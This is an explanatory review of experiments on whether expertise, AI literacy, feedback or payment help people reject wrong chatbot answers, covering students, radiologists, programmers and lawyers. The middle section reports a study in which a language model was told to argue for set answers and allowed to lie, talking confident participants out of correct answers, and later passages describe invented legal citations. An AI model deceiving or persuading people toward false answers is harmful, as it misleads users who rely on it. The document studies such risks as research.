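If the risky questions are to be worth learning, a model's mistakes have to cluster. A model that made mistakes evenly across all subjects would give users nothing to look out for. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for any group of similar questions:

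coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

In the invented example above, the risky group has a coverage of 10/15, or 67%, and an error ratio of 10/10, or 1. High coverage means a warning about this group would cover many of the mistakes. A high error ratio means the warning would not make people distrust too many good answers.

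Stringham and colleagues treated a group of problems as worth teaching if the model got at least one answer in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They looked for such groups in 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each requires, leaving out one skill because accuracy on it was 0%. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had five such groups, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, covering 11.2% of its errors.

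So the mistakes do cluster, which supports this view. But the comparison also suggests that as a model improves, there may be less to teach users about where it fails. A user who had learned GPT-4o's one weak spot would still have no warning about most of its errors. Lowering the cut-off would cover more of them, but users would have a longer list to remember and more good answers to doubt. Two models and one set of maths problems aren't enough to establish a trend, though, and a chatbot that is rarely wrong leaves fewer errors to catch.

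Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people can use descriptions of a model's failures. Twenty participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from marketing to anatomy and said for each one whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating where the model would fail. The average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88), and people without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it (20 percentage points compared with 11).

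The results by subject are a good deal more mixed. Stringham and colleagues count ten subjects in which accuracy improved and four in which it got worse, with one unchanged. (One of the ten is really a catch-all group of questions that fitted none of the descriptions.) These are the largest improvements among the real subjects, followed by all four declines:

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
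|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions name nearly all the subjects that improved but none of the four that got worse. For example, participants had learned that the model does well on sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think that many of them assumed the questions about moral scenarios were similar. Participants predicted that the model would fail on 16 of these questions before the lesson and only 3 afterwards. The percentages imply about 25 answers in each round, so the exact figures mean little, but a fall from 16 to 3 is hard to explain by chance alone.

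These people had learned the lesson but misjudged whether it applied to the question in front of them. This complicates the claim that AI literacy transfers across subjects, because sorting a question into the right group may take some subject knowledge. Someone who has never studied statistics may not be able to tell a question that needs a calculation from one about a concept. The descriptions were also rather vague. When Stringham and colleagues applied the same automated method to advanced mathematics, one description referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could describe almost anything difficult. Better descriptions might prevent some of the confusion.

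The overall improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to them was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on these five rose from 0% before the lesson, when participants had no descriptions to check them against, to 63% afterwards. If they were among the 20 questions that count towards the average, they alone would raise it by about 16 percentage points, which could be much of the improvement. No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so it is hard to say how much people would have improved just from seeing the questions again.

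The participants were not typical users either. Stringham and colleagues first tried six online crowd workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two to have understood the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

A user who predicts an error still has to reject the answer. Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions in 2023 and found that people who studied them were no more accurate when they answered such questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues reply that accuracy is the wrong test, since a person may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer. This is a fair defence of the lesson, but it also means that a user who has learned it well can justifiably doubt an answer without having a better one, a problem that Stringham and colleagues leave open.

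### A two-hour workshop in a French school

The pupils in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* had more opportunity to act on their doubts. At a French middle school, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop, while the other 40 had not.

In the workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text, why the answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent writing is no reason to accept them. They then discussed common faults in chatbot answers and practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary. None of the practice tasks resembled the science problems, so what pupils learned could help on the test only if it carried over from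 other subjects, as it should if this view is right.

Each problem on the test came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts contained the information needed for a good answer. The other three were underspecified, meaning they left out important information, and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Pupils did not know this. For each problem, they used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

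| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The clearest result is that workshop pupils who had let a poor prompt through were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking also seemed to help them. Workshop pupils who asked more often scored roughly 5 points higher out of 20 on their final answers, while the other group showed no such benefit.

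The pattern was similar when pupils replaced a good prompt with their own. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.29 points lower than when they accepted the prompt, and workshop pupils scored 1.61 points higher. The workshop pupils seem to have learned what a prompt needs to contain. If they had learned only distrust, their scores should have fallen as much as the other pupils' when they rejected good prompts. This evidence is indirect, however, because pupils chose when to ask again or rewrite a prompt, and more able pupils may have chosen better.

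The difference in final scores is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). The researchers gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 marks, so 1.09 points out of 20 is about two thirds of one mark across all six problems.

Judgements of correctness come closest to measuring how well pupils could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Pupils in both groups were more inclined to call an answer correct when it followed a well-specified prompt, but the odds ratio between well-specified and poor prompts was 2.52 times as large in the workshop group. To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they inferred the quality of an answer from the kind of prompt. They also analysed only the cases in which a pupil had accepted the suggested prompt, and workshop pupils had already turned down nearly half of the poor prompts. If those were the most obviously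 poor ones, the remaining cases were harder and the result understates the workshop pupils' advantage, but other kinds of selection could have exaggerated it.

Pupils who took the workshop were not clearly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Their average d' was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for pupils who didn't take it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.150). The researchers suggest that the workshop did more to get pupils to act on problems they noticed than to help them notice problems. If so, the habits it taught would be at least as important as the facts. The study can't settle this, because every workshop pupil was taught both.

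The researchers also assigned whole classes to the workshop or the comparison group by timetable rather than at random. The two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody measured how good they were at science, and one class with a strong science teacher could produce a gap of a single point. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, so the workshop group includes only pupils who attended on both days, while the comparison group had to attend only once. If pupils who attend regularly are also better pupils, that would favour the workshop.

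The researchers say they have not shown lasting learning, since the test came two days later and pupils had the chatbot to help them. They also did not count how often pupils accepted wrong answers. An underspecified prompt mostly produces a reply that is too general for the problem, which a pupil can notice by rereading the problem. A single false fact in a confident reply to a good question is much harder to notice. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested pupils on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations in a trial in Estonia and found no benefit from a short lesson.

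## The view that neither protects without feedback and checking

The Estonian pupils may have gained nothing from their lesson because it was too short, but a more pessimistic explanation would also apply to subject knowledge. People who know a fair amount of physics, or know that chatbots make things up, may still accept a wrong answer because they never learned that earlier answers were wrong, did not make the effort to question this one, or had no way to check it. On this view, a physics student and a computer scientist are about as easy to mislead as anyone else until one of these changes.

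### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each and rated their confidence. Many of the questions are counterintuitive. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The correct answer is that it falls. Students got about half of the answers right, as they would by guessing.

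Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model that Jones and colleagues had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

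The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the question discussed, and the adviser was wrong about half the time. In the third, participants had answered the question correctly and were 95% sure on average, so everyone who switched accepted a wrong answer.

| Adviser in the first four conversations | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
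|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Never right | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of participants out of a right answer they had been very confident in. Feedback cut this to 21%. The third experiment assigned people to feedback at random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the drop.

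The top row of the table is less encouraging. When the adviser had been right four times, 67% of the people who got feedback accepted its wrong answer in the fifth conversation, compared with 38% of those who got none. Each group had only about 50 people, but the 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback seems to have taught people how far to trust this adviser, which changes their threshold for accepting its answers, but not how to recognise a wrong one. A good chatbot is much more like the adviser that had been right four times, so feedback on it would probably lead people to accept more of its many right answers and also more of its occasional wrong ones.

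Participants trusted the adviser without first seeing that it had a good record. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of participants switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% switched to a human's.

People who got no feedback could partly tell right advice from wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they gave up their own answer 81% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. But those who had resisted several wrong answers were no warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

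These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot is not set up to mislead people. Participants also had no money at stake and could not look anything up.

### What participants' own knowledge did

Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, formally or independently, on a five-step scale from none to advanced. Those who reported more study were more confident and more often right on the initial questions, but they were no better at resisting persuasion. There was no sign of a relationship between study and persuasion in physics or logic, and in probability those who had studied more were slightly easier to persuade. When the three subjects were pooled, the effect was not significant (p = 0.40).

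This is evidence against the idea that having studied a subject makes people generally harder to mislead, but it's a weak test of expertise. People rated their own knowledge, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The ratings were also only weakly related to whether people could answer the questions. If the reported coefficient is for one step on the scale, and someone at the bottom got 50% of the questions right, someone at the top would get about 57%.

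Jones and colleagues picked questions for the conversations according to whether each participant had answered them correctly, so people who had studied more did not start with more right answers to defend. This design also removes the most obvious way knowledge could help, so the analysis tests whether study helps people beyond giving them the right answer. The analysis concerns resistance to persuasion in general, but a knowledgeable person should resist wrong arguments and give way to right ones.

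Confidence in the initial answer mattered more. Jones and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. These are the model's estimates of how often participants switched to the adviser's answer, with the discrimination measure d' worked out from them:

| Confidence in own answer | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | d' |
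|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.49 |

People who were only half sure could barely tell right advice from wrong. Those who were 90% sure did somewhat better, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to sway. This is partly good news for subject knowledge, since people who really know an answer are usually both confident and right. But confidence alone is a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

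People with a higher need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, also tended to be harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues measured it as one of ten traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. For each standard deviation higher that participants scored, the adviser was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade them. Need for cognition was the only one of the ten traits still significantly linked with persuasion after correction for multiple tests. That link was with changes in confidence, while the link with changes of answer narrowly missed significance.

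Jones and colleagues conclude that expertise may be less useful against persuasion than a willingness to think carefully. They may be right, but they report no direct comparison of the two. The effect of need for cognition is also small compared with the 27-point drop that feedback produced for the adviser that was never right.

### Puzzles that anyone can check

A student who doesn't know why the water level falls can do little to test the adviser's explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people can check for themselves, taken from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. They could find the mistake by adding the prices, since the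 bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. About two thirds could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. They were also more confident overall, at 77% compared with 65%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

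Checking the chatbot's answers here took little more than arithmetic, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain much of the damage. It is harder to show that people did not think, because someone might work through the chatbot's explanation carefully and still miss the trick. People missed it in more than half of the answers they gave without a chatbot.

Shaw and Nave measured several traits, but not subject knowledge or AI literacy. With each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot were about 3.5 times as high. With each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, which they measured with a two-minute reasoning test, the odds were about a quarter as high. People who did well on that test could probably solve more of the puzzles themselves. Reasoning ability is the closest thing to subject knowledge for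 puzzles like these, so this result counts somewhat against the claim that knowledge doesn't protect.

People with a high need for cognition also did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps mostly because they consulted it less often. When they did consult it, they were not clearly less likely to follow its wrong answers (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51). Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't avoid the adviser, which might be one reason need for cognition had only a small effect there.

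Before chatbots became common, researchers already had ways to make people think harder about AI advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier study in which "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they saw an AI's explanation, reduced over-reliance on wrong predictions. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave instead paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They conclude that this may have weakened cognitive surrender, but a wrong chatbot still lowered accuracy. Participants got the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

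### Payment for right answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested payment without feedback in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let people decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely describe online, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

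In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the average share of the six questions that people in each group answered correctly or declined.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Payment explained once* | | | | |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
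| *Reminder at every question* | | | | |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| *Reminder, and AI's answer always shown* | | | | |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that, without payment, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people who would have been right without the AI must therefore have ended up wrong, although a few of those right answers would have been lucky guesses at a colour. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

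Payment closed roughly a third of the gap in accuracy. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the improvement as 9% to 16%, but the 9% is the pooled figure and the 16% comes from a single experiment.) Paid participants asked for advice less often, which may partly explain the improvement. They must also have rejected more of the advice they saw, because payment doubled the share of right answers even when the AI's answer was always on the screen.

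Even so, most of them acted against their own interests. Under the payment rule, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should decline. In the experiment that always showed the AI's answer, the average paid participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for a paid participant without AI.

These results show that motivation matters, but not that payment improved people's judgement, because suspicion alone raises accuracy when the AI is almost always wrong. If the AI had been reliable, declining less often would have been sensible.

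The evidence that AI literacy fails to protect people is even weaker. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically, yet 89% of those who got no feedback still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times. But a one-line warning falls well short of AI literacy, and every participant saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

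### Who is able to check

Some changes to a chatbot's answers help ordinary users even without training. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, so the sources did more than make people suspicious. Visible contradictions, like the one about Brazil's population, also helped. The evidence on marking the uncertain parts of an answer is mixed. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that some ways of showing uncertainty help and others don't. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words, people seemed to follow less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice.

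Users can also challenge the chatbot, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Jones and colleagues' language models gave up their assigned position in only 4% of conversations, but almost every time they did so, they had been arguing for a wrong answer. When a model backed down in a disagreement, it persuaded 8% of participants, compared with 71% when it held firm. Still, this check would have missed most errors. Models arguing for a wrong answer backed down in only 11% of the conversations where the participant disagreed at the outset, and GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. The check also might not work with an everyday chatbot. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answers when users challenge them, and if a chatbot gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones, backing down is not evidence that its answer was wrong.

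If people need feedback, however, they will often have to do without it. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of advice on diet or investments may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice on the covering letter, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. The prompt, clear corrections that helped in the experiments are therefore least likely to be available when people most need them.

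Anyone can check the colour of a football shirt by watching the film, and spotting the contradiction about Brazil takes only a little arithmetic. But Kim and colleagues note that some signs of an unreliable answer may be hard to notice without knowledge of the field. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug for gout and links to a real medical guideline. The patient still has to work out whether the guideline applies to someone with their kidney disease and other medicines. A doctor could check the same link in a minute. Checking answers to questions like this depends partly on learning the subject or finding someone who knows it.

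Subject knowledge can also take the place of feedback, because an expert can recognise an error without being told. In Nourani, King and Ragan's experiment, experts who saw an image classifier fail early continued to distrust it. Jones and colleagues' participants kept trusting an adviser after resisting several of its wrong answers, but few had advanced training, and many of their most confident answers were wrong.

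## Whether experts reject errors on questions they can answer themselves

The physicians in the dermatology study were rarely right on their own, so they had few right answers that a wrong suggestion could change. A fairer test of subject knowledge would be to give experts questions they can answer on their own, add a wrong suggestion, and count how often they abandon the right answer. Novices should get the same questions, because an expert who abandons one right answer in five is still much safer than a novice who abandons four in five.

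### Radiologists and planted errors

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether experts reject errors on questions they can answer themselves. The AI was software that marks suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel, rather than a language model. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

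Inexperienced readers rated these ten scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

The three groups did about equally well on their own, so the very experienced readers did not resist the errors simply because they knew more of the answers. They may have been surer of the answers they had. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn person could change the result. A total can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and just as many change from wrong to right.

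Experts did much worse in a larger experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The researchers set the suggestions themselves and presented them as an AI's, so no language model or other working AI system was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

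| Radiologists | Accuracy, suggestion right | Accuracy, suggestion wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience clearly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists don't seem to have rejected more good advice, since all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. They were also the least likely to follow the adviser when it suggested too high a category, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

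The table doesn't show how many right answers the radiologists gave up. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare these results with readings done without AI. As with the breast imaging residents, part of each difference may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

If inexperienced radiologists would get 50% right alone and very experienced ones 70%, wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy by about 30 points in the first group and 25 in the second. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, but the inexperienced radiologists would still have lost a larger share of their right answers, about 60% compared with 35%. The wrong suggestions would have done the very experienced group no harm only if these radiologists were right less than 46% of the time on their own, which seems unlikely.

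The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made things worse. Experienced radiologists can often tell without feedback that an adviser is reliable, so their knowledge may have given them good reason to trust the system just before it started making mistakes.

Experts may also look less carefully once an AI has given its answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Their eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time. Experience doesn't help a radiologist who barely looks at a tumour, because they have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's.

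### Wrong answers from language models

In breast imaging, experts seem far less affected by wrong advice when it comes from a language model. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT's risk estimates, advanced residents' BI-RADS accuracy was 2.7 points lower with wrong estimates than with right ones. The difference was 36.8 points for the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

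Residents are unlikely to know more about mammograms than very experienced radiologists, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference between the groups. The residents worked from written findings, and having to rate their confidence in every AI estimate may have prompted them to question it. The scoring was also lenient, because it treated categories 1 and 2 as equivalent, and 4 and 5 as equivalent. The residents' resistance was still real, but these details suggest that how well experts resist an error depends heavily on how easy the task makes it to notice.

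How the AI presents its answer also matters. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis in their own words.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4. Of those given advice, some saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Others saw five possible diagnoses, ordered from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The rest read a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The single diagnosis was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, the first diagnosis on the list in 7, and the step-by-step diagnosis in 4.

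The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, and the discrimination measure d' calculated from those rates. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts. Some entries are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong.

| GPT-4's answer | Same diagnosis, GPT-4 right | Same diagnosis, GPT-4 wrong | d' |
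|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% | 0.8 at most |
| Step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8 to 2.1 |

With two of the three formats, the radiologists told right diagnoses from wrong ones much better than Shaw and Nave's participants, whose d' was about 0.6. But these figures include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis on their own.

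By contrast, most radiologists who saw the list repeated its wrong first diagnosis, even though the right one was second in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop looking for others. That can't explain the three cases where the right diagnosis was already on the list. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, and the list's mistakes may have been harder to spot, but the gap of more than 30 points seems too large for that to explain all of it.

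Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the explanations are compared with a list of diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis repeated GPT-4's mistakes about as often as those who saw a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group was the most accurate, at 12.2 percentage points above the radiologists who worked alone, but it also received the most correct diagnoses and followed more of them. It was still more accurate than the groups shown the other two formats after adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, but that analysis covers all cases rather than only those GPT-4 got wrong.

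The study also compares general radiologists with specialists, such as those who focus on the brain or the abdomen. On cases from their own field, specialists who saw the step-by-step argument were about 13 points more accurate than specialists who worked alone, while the list made no clear difference. General radiologists, whose results cover all 20 cases, also did better with the argument than with the list. The format therefore mattered even for specialists. It is unclear whether specialist knowledge helped anyone reject errors, because Spitzer and colleagues did not report the two groups' responses to wrong diagnoses separately and included no novices for comparison.

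### Programmers

Most of the experiments are in medicine, but programming may be a cleaner test because a short piece of code usually contains everything a programmer needs to work out what it does. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a result is what it should be and stops the program if it isn't.

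One of the functions returns each number that two lists have in common once. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The wrong assertion leaves the duplicate in and gives the expected result as 1, 1, so the correct result fails. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised it as right.

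That was the most extreme case. Overall, programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and caught 49.0% of the wrong ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Their d' was about 0.6, no better than that of ordinary people on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. This counts against the idea that protection increases steadily with expertise, but it doesn't show that programming knowledge is useless. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience and at least moderate skill in Python, so the study had no complete beginners and few veterans. The analysis was also exploratory, and a sample of 86 could easily miss a modest effect.

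Programmers who can write a function may also miss the flaw in a logical statement about it. Nearly all of these programmers could probably have written the function that compares two lists. Ten others thought aloud while they judged assertions, and many compared an assertion with the description of the function clause by clause. Someone using that method can catch a missing requirement but may overlook a clause that sounds right and does the wrong thing. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they often constructed a counterexample. This was their most reliable check, but they usually used it to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they had less reason to use it when nothing looked suspicious.

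Other studies of programmers also give little sign that experience is enough, though they test it less directly:

- In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 15 professional engineers wrote security-relevant code with AI assistants. Whether they had learned their trade before or after such tools became common did not reliably predict how secure their code was.
- *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that less experienced programmers fixed more bugs with a language model, while those with at least five years of experience did somewhat better without one. They may have accepted bad fixes, but they may also have lost time reading suggestions they didn't need.
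- Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested the expertise of 173 programmers and then showed them AI-generated solutions to a problem. Explanatory comments in the code affected how much of it they adopted, regardless of their expertise. Adopting code is only a mistake if the code is wrong, however, and the measure was simply how similar their final code was to the AI's.

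A real comparison would require giving the same planted errors to non-programmers, beginners and professionals. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) notes that most studies cover only one of these groups. It also reports that developers at every level know AI-generated code carries risks but don't consistently check it more carefully as a result.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are a well-known example outside the laboratory. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers have included these in court filings. No lawyer knows every decision from memory, but any lawyer can look one up to check that it exists.

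*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, July 2026) reports that one database listed 1,598 cases of submissions with invented sources, from both lawyers and people who represented themselves. Specialist legal software hasn't removed the problem. In April 2026 a United States federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026).

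These cases prove that people who can check citations don't always do so. They provide very little evidence of how well legal training protects people, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. The 1,598 cases in the database would mean that lawyers and litigants missed about half of the drafts with invented citations if chatbots had produced 3,200 such drafts, but only about 1% if chatbots had produced 160,000.

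A rising count of court cases with invented citations could likewise mean that people have become more careless, that more of them use chatbots, or that judges have become better at spotting the inventions. Counting lawyers separately from people without legal training would not be enough to fix this. If lawyers accounted for a third of the cases, that could be a good or a terrible record, depending on how many lawyers and how many lay litigants had received invented citations from chatbots.

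The count also misses other kinds of error. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a practitioner describes an opposing party's brief in which all the case law was real, but which referred to a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. Someone who checked only the citations would have found nothing wrong.

The filings in the database are there because somebody checked them. Often this must have been a judge or an opposing lawyer, who had much the same training as the lawyer who filed the document but more reason to doubt it. Legal knowledge seems to be enough to catch these errors when a lawyer has a motive to use it.

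Bad experiences might supply that motive. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. These encounters may have taught them to check, as we would expect if people need feedback. But students who check more will also find more invented citations, so their checking could explain the encounters instead. The students also reported their own habits, and may have overstated how much they check.

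Experiments could settle some of this, but they often use students as well. The study summarised in Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested law students rather than practising lawyers, on tasks more structured than much real legal work. A test like Dratsch and colleagues', with planted errors and lawyers at several levels of experience, would be far more informative than another count of court filings.

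### Hard cases, short deadlines and missing records

Experts seem most likely to accept wrong AI answers near the limits of their knowledge. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved participants' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

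The breast imaging residents show a similar pattern. Early residents had the most trouble with cancers, choosing the right BI-RADS category only 44% of the time even when the AI's estimate was right. Their accuracy also dropped most on these cases when the estimate was wrong, to 16%. Advanced residents, who knew much more about classifying cancers, chose the right category 84% of the time with right estimates and 76% with wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 25 judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

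This matters because experts also mostly ask chatbots about what they don't know. A dermatologist probably won't ask a chatbot about an ordinary case of eczema, but may well ask about a rash they have never seen. An experiment on routine questions could therefore find that expertise protects strongly against wrong answers, even if that protection is mostly absent when experts actually seek advice.

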